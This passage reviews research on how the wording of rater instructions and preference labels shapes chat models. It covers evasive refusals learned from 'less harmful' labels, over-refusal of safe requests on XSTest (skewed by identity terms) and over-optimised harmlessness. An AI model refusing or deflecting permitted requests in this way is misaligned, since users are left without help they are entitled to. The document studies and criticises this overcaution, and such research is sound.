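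A worker comparing an evasive refusal with an engaged one has little reason to call either more harmful. The researchers also discarded every comparison where the worker chose the weakest level of preference. That rule probably removed many of the pairs that could have distinguished the two kinds of refusal, though they do not say so.

A preference model still has to score both kinds of refusal, and it can do so only through their results against other responses. Suppose that flat refusals beat harmful responses on 98% of labels. Explanations beat them on 95%, because an explanation occasionally gives away a usable detail. These numbers are invented, but the Bradley-Terry formula then gives

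$$r_{\text{refusal}}-r_{\text{explanation}}=\log\frac{0.98}{0.02}-\log\frac{0.95}{0.05}\approx 3.89-2.94=0.95.$$

The preference model would predict that raters choose the flat refusal over the explanation 72% of the time, even if no rater had compared the two. Reinforcement learning would then make the chat model more likely to give flat refusals.

Earlier in Bai and colleagues' project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The researchers compared the preference model's scores for the trained model's responses with its scores for the responses in the dataset. On red-team requests, the trained model's responses scored at the extreme top of the range, where the preference model had seen few examples, but on ordinary requests they scored well within it. The researchers concluded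 that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness requests during reinforcement learning, without changing the labels. Some evasiveness remained. When asked "How do we get rid of homeless people?", a later model replied that it didn't understand the question. For future data, the researchers planned to have workers choose the best response and to give them clearer instructions to prevent the earlier confusion.

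The people who ran the project proposed this explanation, and it fits what they saw, but they did not test it by collecting the same kind of data with a different question. They also shifted the emphasis in their later account. In the main text of *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues write that they had simply asked workers for the more harmless response, and that this probably favoured evasiveness. In a footnote, they add that asking for the more *harmful* response may have contributed.

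The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem was that engagement earns no credit under the "harmless" criterion, raters need another criterion. If conversations kept getting worse, raters could keep the same criterion but continue each conversation from the better response. Audits of the finished labels can show whether they favour refusals, but not which cause was responsible.

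### Telling raters to prefer engagement

By December 2022, the same group wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, so it changed the instructions for the workers who compared finished models. If two responses were similarly harmless, workers should now choose the more nuanced, transparent and thoughtful one over the more evasive one. The new instruction applied only to these tests, and the human labels used for training still came from the earlier period.

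Bai and colleagues turned the workers' choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If one model's score is $\Delta$ points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 means winning 76%. In the April tests, the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels scored far higher on harmlessness than the helpfulness-only model, but the gap was much smaller in the December tests. The researchers believe the instruction raised the helpfulness-only model's score and lowered the other model's, because the other model often gave canned refusals.

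The instruction could plausibly explain the small gap, but several other things had changed. Workers from Surge AI did the December comparisons, whereas most earlier workers came from Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers had also improved the underlying language models and dropped a preliminary training step. The December tests included new models trained on AI-generated harmlessness labels, so the existing models were compared against a different set of models. Nobody had both groups of workers judge the same responses under both instructions. In one figure caption, the researchers state that the instruction caused the small gap, but elsewhere they say only that they suspect or believe it did.

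Another result in *Constitutional AI* supports their explanation more strongly. The harmlessness Elo score of the model trained on both kinds of labels fell late in training, yet the same model became steadily less harmful on a separate measure of absolute harm. For that measure, Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict how red-team workers rated their own success, on a scale from 0 to 4, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 requests. Changes in the underlying models cannot explain the disagreement, since both measures are of the same model during the same training run.

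An increasingly evasive model would produce this pattern, because it would do less harm but lose more comparisons to harmless responses that were less evasive. The evidence is still indirect. The researchers picked the 64 requests by hand, and they warn that different workers may use the 0-to-4 scale differently.

If the explanation is right, the December "harmlessness" scores measured harmlessness plus some credit for engagement, so they are not comparable with the April scores, despite the shared name. The instruction also favoured the new models, which the researchers had designed to avoid evasion. It probably explains part of those models' lead but is unlikely to explain all of it, because they also became less harmful on the absolute measure.

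### How other developers divided the question

When OpenAI's contractors labelled training data for InstructGPT, they were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers cared more about those two qualities in the end, but training for them meant deciding when the model should refuse. They left those decisions for later work because different applications can tolerate different risks, and a model that learned to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

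OpenAI also stopped asking contractors whether a response was potentially harmful, because answering required too much guessing about how someone might use the response. OpenAI's narrower replacements included whether the response contained violent content and whether it denigrated a protected group.

OpenAI's training contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers about 63% of the time. These figures don't show how much the instructions affected agreement, because they compare different groups of people and the two projects used different kinds of requests. OpenAI's screening of its contractors does not seem to explain the difference either, because a second group that had not gone through it agreed about 77% of the time.

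Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta gave raters separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety when developing *Llama 2*, and trained a preference model for each. They reasoned that a response with detailed bomb-making instructions could be helpful but unsafe, and that separate guidelines let them give raters more specific directions.

During safety labelling, raters also recorded whether each response was safe. Only the preferred response was safe in 18% of pairs, both were safe in 47%, and neither was in 35%. The researchers included no pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because they believed safer responses would also be better. This kept contradictory labels out of the safety data, but it also removed the pairs that would have shown raters disagreeing with this assumption.

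In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked raters which response in each pair was more helpful, leaving safety aside, and which was more harmless. If a rater thinks A is more helpful and B is safer, the labels record both judgements. Anthropic's data cannot show such conflicts, because raters answered only one of the questions for each pair.

Dai and colleagues also compared this method with asking for a single overall preference. Raters agreed on about 69% of helpfulness labels and 67% of harmlessness labels, but on 62% of overall preferences. These modest differences are consistent with the idea that some disagreement about which response is "better" comes from people weighing helpfulness and safety differently. But higher agreement does not make a label more valid, because raters could agree more simply because a narrower question leaves out considerations that matter to them.

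### Asking for facts or for a verdict

All of these projects changed several things besides the instructions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues ran a more controlled test of wording in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (*Science Advances*, 2023). They tested whether people judge the same item differently when asked about its factual features than when asked whether it breaks a rule.

The researchers wrote policies for several kinds of material, including a dress code for photographs of clothing and a housing rule against aggressive dogs. One group of participants, who did not know about the housing rule, saw a photograph of a dog and answered factual questions, such as whether the dog looked aggressive. The researchers counted a violation whenever a participant reported a prohibited feature. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether the dog violated it.

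The factual questions produced more violations, with an average difference ranging from about 8% for the dress code to about 20% for the dogs. People who know that their answer amounts to a verdict seem to allow for exceptions or give the benefit of the doubt. Someone may agree that a dog looks aggressive without thinking that its owner has broken the rule.

The difference carried over to machine learning models, and those trained on the factual labels were more likely to report violations that people judging the rule directly had not found. This matters for any developer who collects descriptions of responses, such as "contains medical advice" or "mentions a weapon", and converts them into judgements of harm.

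The result does not transfer directly to preference labels, because participants judged one item at a time. If a factual question made raters harsher towards both responses in a pair by the same amount, the preference label would not change. The label could flip only if the wording affected one response more than the other. That might happen when one response mentions a dangerous subject to warn against it and the other avoids the subject. Raters asked whether a response contains dangerous information would mark down the warning, while raters asked whether it breaks a safety policy might not.

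### Reworded items and inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether raters' answers reflect preferences. They cite decades of survey research that found people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are concerned about judgements on matters such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

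To test how much wording matters, researchers used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar requests where the same people had rated both, which gave 673 observations. They considered three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words, and thought that in the other four, one request was clearly more harmful.

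They classed 78 observations (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, a rater's scores for supposedly equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, a rater scored the supposedly worse request as less harmful by more than 15 points. Only the equivalent pairs bear directly on rewording, and their rate of strong inconsistency was 16.7%.

| Subject of the equivalent requests | Mean harm rating, version A | Mean harm rating, version B | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
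|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe operation of a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

More than a fifth of raters changed their scores substantially for the app requests, but they moved in both directions and the average barely changed. For the reactor requests, the average fell by almost 15 points. A preference model trained on many people's labels might be largely unaffected by changes that cancel out, but it would learn a shift in the average.

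The 16.7% may not be the effect of wording alone, because the pairs may not be equivalent. One app request specifies "without exploiting them", while the other asks for "detailed steps". Elsewhere in the analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues count a stated protective purpose as a real difference between two requests about self-injury. A rater who applied that standard to the app requests would have good reason to score them differently. One researcher made all of these decisions, and they acknowledge in the paper that others might disagree.

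The analysis also lacks a baseline for how much people's scores vary when the wording stays the same. That variation can be large. In a second dataset, PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange with the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated a simple exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common such changes are, only that a large change in score between two wordings of a request need not come from the rewording.

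The researchers reworded the *item* that people rated but kept the question about harm the same. Their results show that judgements of harm can be unstable, but not what happens when "less harmful" is replaced with "safer". A follow-up survey with 15 participants came closer to testing the wording of the question. Its materials included one response with two versions of the question, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?" But the published framing results cover only two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points across those pairs, and the shift was statistically significant in one of them. With 15 people and two pairs, this is weak evidence about wording in general.

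### What happens when developers remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

$$\text{inconsistency ratio}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of that rater's scores}}.$$

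A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as in a random selection of requests. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than those above it. The researchers report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

The size of that effect is uncertain. In the detailed simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so 17 changes would be about 11%, and all 28 just under 19%. The 18.6% may therefore combine both sets, although the paper does not show the calculation. It also gives no figure for a random half of the raters, which would show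 how many verdicts change simply because the group is smaller.

The abstract's claim that filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points has a similar problem. That figure is the difference between the mean ratings of the two halves. If the halves are equal in size, the overall mean lies midway between theirs, so removing one half moves it by only about 6.6 points.

The ratio may also partly measure how much a rater distinguishes between requests on the same theme, rather than how consistent they are. Someone who gives every request about self-harm a score of 95 has no variance within that theme and looks perfectly consistent, while someone who gives a request for prevention advice 10 and a request for methods 95 looks inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores a month later. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove some of the more discerning raters, which might be part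 of the reason the remaining ones appear stricter.

The inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks and varied with the kind of content, so Ghafouri and colleagues reject the objection that they are simply inattention, which developers could fix with clearer tasks and better screening. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences between raters, so a developer could not easily screen for consistency in advance. Inattention still explains some cases, such as that of a rater who gave 91 out of 100 to a response that only repeated the user's message.

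Another objection is that errors average out over a large dataset, or that a better statistical model could account for them. The app requests support this view, and the reactor requests count against it. The researchers argue that a developer should discard an answer from someone with no opinion, but rewrite the question if people are interpreting it differently. They concede that they have not shown how common these problems are in other preference datasets, or whether filtering would produce a better preference model.

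Consistency checks also miss what Coyne calls fragmentation, because raters who interpret "helpful" differently will all pass a repeat test if each keeps to one interpretation. To find such differences, developers would have to interview raters or compare answer patterns between groups.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing the wording of a question by giving raters different versions and comparing the results. In their view, a fair test compares questions about the same quality, such as "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" Comparing "Is this response accurate?" with "Is this response accurate and complete?" would not be fair, because the longer version adds a criterion. They estimate that a programme combining such tests with repeated items would add 15 to 25% to the cost of collecting labels.

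## What finished preference datasets turn out to reward

Most published preference datasets contain answers to only one wording of the question, so nobody can compare wordings within them. Researchers can still look for criteria that would have produced the same labels.

### Recovering principles from labels

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses the method of *Constitutional AI*, in which developers write principles and a model judge uses them to produce labels. Its five-step procedure starts with the labels and searches for a *constitution*, here a short list of principles that lets a model judge reproduce those labels.

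1. A language model sees a pair and the winner, and proposes short rules that might explain the choice, each beginning "Select the response that". A separate prompt asks for rules that pick out bad responses, because one prompt rarely produced both kinds.
2. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, so that rules with similar meanings lie close together, and a clustering algorithm groups them.
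3. The researchers keep one random rule from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining rule to every pair and answers A, B or "not applicable".
5. The researchers drop rules that don't help to reproduce the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. They rank the rest by right answers minus wrong ones and keep the top few, usually five.

A model judge then labels pairs using only the finished constitution, and its agreement rate with the original labels measures how well the constitution fits them. The testing in steps 4 and 5 is essential. When Findeis and colleagues picked rules at random instead of testing them, agreement in one experiment fell from 66% to 41%. A language model can suggest a plausible reason for almost any single choice, but many of those reasons don't predict the choices in other pairs.

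The table compares recovered constitutions with a generic prompt that asks for the best response. Each AlpacaEval label is the majority vote of four people. For each run, the researchers drew 65 pairs to build the constitution and another 65 to test it.

| Labels to reproduce | Model judge | Agreement, generic prompt | Agreement, recovered constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary rules, such as cats over dogs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
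| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, every label flipped | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| AlpacaEval, every label flipped | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |

The method works well on the arbitrary rules, and it may have revealed an error in the paper. Findeis and colleagues list "prefer green over blue color" as one of the rules, but their best constitution favoured blue and still reproduced 29 of the 30 labels. Ten of the 30 pairs were about colour, so the labels probably favoured blue.

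The human labels are harder to interpret. GPT-4o agreed with people more often without a constitution, so the 68% doesn't show that the recovered principles were the ones people used. GPT-4o may already favor most of the responses people prefer. Flipping the labels removes that advantage, and the constitution then helps GPT-4o a great deal. But asking GPT-4o for the best response and inverting its answer would have scored 72%, compared with 66% using the constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than chance with the same constitutions, so a low agreement rate can also mean that the judge is bad at following principles that conflict with its default judgments.

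Some of the recovered principles favor apparent flaws. On the unflipped AlpacaEval labels, the best and the median of six constitutions both began with a rule to select the response that "includes redundant information". The worst had no such rule and began with one favoring a neutral, informative tone. The best reproduced 47 of its 65 test labels and the worst 41 of 65, on different samples. That gap is too small to show which constitution describes the raters better. When the researchers later tested the redundancy rule on all 648 pairs, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge, it applied to only 7% of them and matched the human choice on 45% of those. The first rule in a constitution built from 65 pairs may therefore be a poor guide to the whole dataset.

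Findeis and colleagues also built constitutions from 100 labels in each half of HH-RLHF. All the harmlessness constitutions included principles against promoting illegal actions, while the helpfulness ones often included principles about a helpful tone and engaging with the user. Neither kind worked well on the other half. The method can distinguish labels collected under two very different questions, although the requests in the two halves also differed greatly.

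### What won under "less harmful"

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read the winning responses themselves. They sorted about 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of those that the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF records as preferred, into three categories:

- 11.8% were *acceptable*, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request.
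- 44.5% were *unhelpful*. The assistant produced nonsense, repeated the request or failed to understand it. Asked for a list of perverse words, one replied with an unfilled placeholder.
- 43.7% were *harmful*, and won only because the alternative was worse.

The boundaries between categories are blurry. When the researchers categorised 400 conversations a second time, agreement was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), though the overall shares hardly changed.

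The share of winning responses that were unhelpful fits Anthropic researchers' explanation for evasive models, since a garbled response can win the same way as a flat refusal. But Chehbouni and colleagues did not categorise the losing responses. If just as many of those were garbled, the labels would reflect no preference for garbled responses.

The share of preferred responses that are harmful probably depends more on the response pairs than on the question's wording. If both responses in a pair are harmful, the preferred one will be harmful however the question is worded. In BeaverTails, a related dataset whose raters ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, 45% of the preferred responses were still harmful.

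To see what models learn from HH-RLHF, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models, chosen because they had not had extensive safety training. They trained one version of each on only the helpfulness half and another on both halves. They then tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 safe requests that may sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones.

| Base model | Safe requests refused, helpfulness half only | Safe requests refused, both halves | Unsafe requests refused, helpfulness half only | Unsafe requests refused, both halves |
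|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

Many of these refusals look like confusion. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also matches apologies for not understanding. When they asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on both halves generated an apology for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from the GPT-2 model trained on both halves, compared with 0.1% for the helpfulness-only version.

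This doesn't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because the researchers trained each model to imitate the preferred responses before applying DPO. A model could learn to say "I don't understand" at that stage even if the labels didn't favor the phrase.

The content of the requests also affected refusals. The GPT-2 model trained on both halves refused 92% of safe requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness half of the data, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness half. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms lowered refusals of safe XSTest requests from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but raised them slightly for Pythia. Some of the over-refusal therefore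 seems to come from the subjects of the red-team conversations, and rewording the comparison question would not have removed it.

### The same features in different datasets

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) look for patterns without using a model to infer the reason for each choice. They represent each response in a pair as an embedding and subtract one embedding from the other to capture how the responses differ. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with only about four active for any pair. A language model names each feature by comparing pairs in which the feature is strong, and another model checks the name on 300 other pairs.

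Up to this point the labels play no part. The features show only what a dataset is able to measure, since raters cannot express a preference about something on which the responses never differ. To find out what raters did prefer, Movva and colleagues fit

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta z+\gamma\,\Delta\ell)$$

where $z$ is how much more of the feature A has than B, and $\Delta\ell$ is the standardised difference in word count. A positive $\beta$ means that the feature predicts winning between responses of similar length. They report the result as a change in win rate.

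The table gives some of these changes, in percentage points, for five of the seven datasets. PRISM contains conversations about values and controversial topics, and the researchers compared each rater's top-ranked response with their bottom-ranked one. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between chatbots. The Reddit labels are upvotes on comments, so no one asked those raters a comparison question.

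| Dataset | Tone | Refusing or engaging | Hedging or committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral, no profanity: +14 | Engages with violent or illegal requests: −14 | Uncertain or deflecting: −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | – | Fulfils a harmful request: −34 | – |
| PRISM | Neutral and formal: +9 | Won't give opinions on controversial topics: −14 | Asserts definitive opinions: −8 |
| Chatbot Arena | – | Refuses the request: −31 | Cautious, noncommittal framing: −21 |
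| Reddit | Informal or slang: +7 | – | Definitive answer: +8 |

The datasets conflict most sharply over refusals. Raters for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF tended to reject responses that complied with harmful requests, while Arena voters tended to reject refusals, including correct refusals of toxic requests. A preference model trained on the Arena labels learned to do the same, and chose the right response on only 8.9% of the safety items in a standard test where guessing gives 25%. When Movva and colleagues flipped the 1,000 labels on which the anti-refusal feature was strongest, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the rest of the test.

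The datasets also differ on tone in a similar way. A separate comparison used a model judge to check every dataset for the same features. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred in the Reddit and Arena data, but less likely in HH-RLHF.

The preference for formatting is more consistent. Headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points on Arena. In Community Alignment, another dataset of conversations about values, using prose instead of a list lowered it by 48 points. The PRISM results are mixed. Findeis and colleagues found that a rule favouring numbered lists matched 72% of PRISM choices where it applied, but in the feature analysis a single high-level response without lists had a 5-point advantage. They did not control for length, which might explain the disagreement, since lists are often longer.

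Movva and colleagues hold length constant, so the figures for length come from Findeis and colleagues. A rule to select the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 58% of applicable choices in PRISM, 57% in Arena and 52% in AlpacaEval. This preference for length is modest, but the rule applied to nearly every pair in PRISM and Arena.

The two methods also produce different kinds of explanation. Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from *Inverse Constitutional AI*. The principles did not include the Arena voters' dislike of refusals. Some were as broad as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", from which a developer could learn little more than that raters chose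 the better response.

The features explain the least on HH-RLHF. They achieve 30% of a trained preference model's improvement over guessing there, compared with 93% on Arena and 67% on average across datasets. One possible reason is that a preference model can use the request to infer which of the two questions the annotator was asked, whereas each feature has one fixed effect across the whole dataset. Movva and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding the request to a similar model, but that model was linear and could not reverse a feature's effect from one kind of request to another.

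Pooling HH-RLHF's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons can also hide what each question rewarded. Deflecting lowers the win rate by 14 points overall, yet many of the harmlessness winners that Chehbouni and colleagues read were deflections or failures. These findings can both be true because helpfulness comparisons make up about 73% of the dataset. For example, using invented numbers, if deflecting were equally common in both sets but lowered the win rate by 25 points in helpfulness comparisons and raised it by 15 in harmlessness comparisons, the pooled effect would be $0.73\times(-25)+0.27\times 15\approx -14$ points.

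### Why the question cannot take all the credit

The conflict over refusals may reflect what the labellers wanted, not just whether the question said "less harmful" or "better". Arena visitors write their own requests, and someone who has just asked for an explicit story is unlikely to vote for a refusal, whatever the website asks. HH-RLHF's red-team workers, by contrast, were looking for bad behaviour.

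What a preference dataset rewards also depends on which responses raters compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction for starting conversations, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, which often differed in whether they engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment used one model, prompted to write four responses with "diverse values", so its responses differ more in content, such as budget or luxury travel. Raters also disagree when given the same task. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists, although the average preference is strongly for lists.

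A feature can also predict choices without being the reason for them. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate for a response. The examples suggest that raters disliked the irrelevance of these mentions. Users asked about outfits for a formal event or how to build a website, and the losing response included a lecture about the environment. Hostility to the subject itself seems less likely, since about 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

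The way pairs are selected can also make people seem to prefer a trait that didn't drive their choices. Findeis and colleagues inferred that one regional group of PRISM participants preferred concise responses, but they used only pairs in which that group preferred the model Mistral-7b. Mistral-7b may write concisely, and the group may have preferred its responses for another reason.

As a partial check, 60% of raters' written explanations in Community Alignment mentioned something related to at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. This is a loose match, because the model that compared them counted an explanation as matching even if the rater liked what the feature's description said to avoid.

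The raters' real reasons may not matter much to a developer about to train on the labels, because a preference model can still learn from these pairs to penalise sustainability and apply that penalty to questions where the environment is relevant. Working out how much the question's wording contributed is harder, because the same rater has to judge the same pairs under different wordings. This costs much less with a model judge than with people.

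## Changing the criterion a model judge is given

A model judge can answer hundreds of questions about the same pair of responses at little cost, without its earlier answers affecting later ones. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with 185 principles. Three were generic: choose the response that "provides the better answer", "is more helpful" or "is less harmful". The others came from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, suggestions from the American public, survey items that psychologists use to measure values, and definitions of toxic and constructive comments. A language model rewrote them all to begin "Choose the response that", and the researchers corrected about one in nine by hand.

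The judge was Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024. It compared responses in 1,800 conversations, each with one user request and two responses, one of which people had preferred. The conversations were split into three groups, apparently of equal size. The harmlessness group came from HH-RLHF and from PRISM conversations about values and controversies, the helpfulness group from HH-RLHF and Reddit, and the general group from everyday chats. For every principle and conversation, the prompt contained three worked examples followed by the two responses in random order. The researchers took the letter to which the judge gave the higher probability as its verdict, and collected 333,000 verdicts in total.

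On average, the judge agreed with people's choices 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 56.4% on harmlessness data, 58.6% on helpfulness data and 58.5% on general chats. The table shows some of the principles that Kyrychenko and colleagues highlight.

| "Choose the response that..." | Conversations | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| provides the better answer | Helpfulness | 68.5% |
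| is more helpful | Helpfulness | 66.8% |
| respects the customs of traditional culture or religion (paraphrased) | Helpfulness | 65.6% |
| is most peaceful, ethical, and respectful | Harmlessness | 61.6% |
| respects the user's rights to work, education, healthcare and so on (paraphrased) | Harmlessness | 61.6% |
| ensures the user's personal safety and security | Harmlessness | 61.6% |
| helps the user take care of people they are close to | All | 62.5% |
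| is least intended to build a relationship with the user | All | 51.1% |

"Better" scored 1.7 points higher than "more helpful", a difference of about 10 conversations out of 600. That difference is too small to show which wording is better, even on data focused on helpfulness.

The principle about traditional customs matched people's choices almost as often as "more helpful" did, even though half of the helpfulness conversations came from Reddit, including forums about physics and baking, where customs seldom matter. When a principle didn't apply, the judge probably used its general preference between the responses. If so, much of the 66.8% for "more helpful" may have little to do with the word "helpful". That would also explain why a principle about caring for loved ones ranked first overall. The lowest-ranked principles, such as those against giving financial or medical advice, may have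 done badly because they led the judge to depart from general preferences that people mostly shared.

Kyrychenko and colleagues checked whether the judge could follow a principle. On 50 examples they wrote, it chose the intended response 90.0% of the time. But when they swapped in a principle written for a different example, it still chose that response 77.1% of the time. They attribute this mostly to principles that fit several examples, though a strong default preference in the judge would have the same effect.

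The appendix lists the "less harmful" prompt as "Minimize Harm", but Kyrychenko and colleagues give no agreement figure for it on any of the data. They also don't report how "better" did on the harmlessness conversations. The experiment included all three generic prompts, but the published results compare only two of them, on one kind of data.

### Positive and negative wording

Two of the researchers labelled each principle as positive, if it named what a response should contain, or negative, if it named what a response should avoid. They also separated principles about lasting traits, such as being reliable, from principles about behaviour, such as avoiding advice. They then fitted a logistic regression to the 333,000 verdicts:

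$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{positive}+\beta_2\,\text{trait}+u_{\text{principle}}+v_{\text{conversation}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the judge agrees with people, and the last two terms account for differences in difficulty between principles and between conversations. The *odds ratio* for positive wording, $e^{\beta_1}$, was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32), and for trait wording it was 0.95.

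In the first result, positive principles have 27% higher odds of matching human preferences. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe them as 27% more likely to match, but the probability rises by less than that. A 55% chance of agreement means odds of $0.55/0.45=1.22$. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, which is a probability of $1.55/2.55$, or about 61%, a gain of six percentage points. If the judge already had a 90% chance of agreeing, the same odds ratio would raise it only to 92%. The trait result is smaller and would lower a 55% chance to about 54%.

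A six-point gain would be useful if a developer could get it by rewording a principle. The regression can't show that rewording would produce this gain, because the positive and negative principles also differ in content. Kyrychenko and colleagues illustrate the contrast with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but most of the 185 principles have no such counterpart. Dozens of the positive principles are about supporting the user's independence, family and ambitions. Many of the negative ones are about medical advice, conspiracy theories, or an AI implying that it has feelings.

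Another part of the analysis suggests that content could account for the whole effect. The researchers grouped principles by how similarly the judge chose under them. Compared with guessing, the odds ratio was 1.86 for a group about ethics, freedoms and rights, and 1.39 for a group about neutrality and caution. The ratio between the two is 1.34, slightly larger than the effect of positive wording. The researchers describe the ethics principles as mainly positively worded and the caution principles as mainly negatively worded, but the framing regression did not control for group.

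The hand-coding also adds some uncertainty. In the appendix, the coders marked a principle about "avoiding any harm to humanity" as positive and one favouring "control or dominance over people and resources" as negative. Both labels look reversed under the researchers' definition. The coders may have been responding to whether the value was good.

### What the fine-tuned models learned

Kyrychenko and colleagues then used principles to train two models. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B and 11,230 requests from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. For one model, each label was based on a principle drawn at random from 58 in Anthropic's constitution. For the other, they drew the principles from 15 of those 58, selected for being distinct from one another and stable in the grouping analysis.

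Both models improved on safety benchmarks. Scores for resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.447 to 0.580 with 58 principles and to 0.679 with 15. Scores for exaggerated safety, where lower is better, fell from 0.560 to 0.420 and 0.390, respectively. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics held steady or improved slightly.

The researchers tested whether the models followed individual principles by having them answer 300 new requests. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B acted as judge and compared each answer with the untrained model's answer, once for each of the 58 principles. The *win rate* is the share of requests on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

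| "Choose the response that..." | Win rate, 58 principles | Win rate, 15 principles |
|---|---|---|
| is least threatening or aggressive | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| avoids medical advice or an air of medical authority (paraphrased) | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| is most harmless, helpful, and honest | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| is the most helpful, honest, and harmless | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| answers in a friendly, conscientious manner (paraphrased) | 25.7% | 23.3% |
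| shows moral awareness without condescension (paraphrased) | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Average over all 58 principles | 45.5% | 45.9% |

On average, the judge preferred the untrained model. Of the ten principles with the highest win rates, eight were negative, and of the ten with the lowest, eight were positive. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models may follow clear prohibitions more easily than abstract aims such as benefiting humanity. The pattern is weaker than it looks, because four of the eight negative principles in the top ten are close variants about not offending people from non-western cultures, and the principle with the lowest win rate was also coded as negative.

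Their results also give a reason to doubt that the models learned principles one by one. Each principle supplied about 190 labels when there were 58 principles and about 750 when there were 15. If models learn a principle from its own labels, its win rate should rise when its share nearly quadruples. Ten of the 15 selected principles appear in the published results. Win rates rose for six of them, by between 0.3 and 5.7 points, and fell for four. They rose by similar amounts for principles that supplied no labels to the model trained with 15 principles. It seems more likely that each model learned the overall tendency of its mixed labels, as the theory of hidden context would predict. For example, a more guarded tone would win under caution principles and lose under friendliness ones, whatever their grammar.

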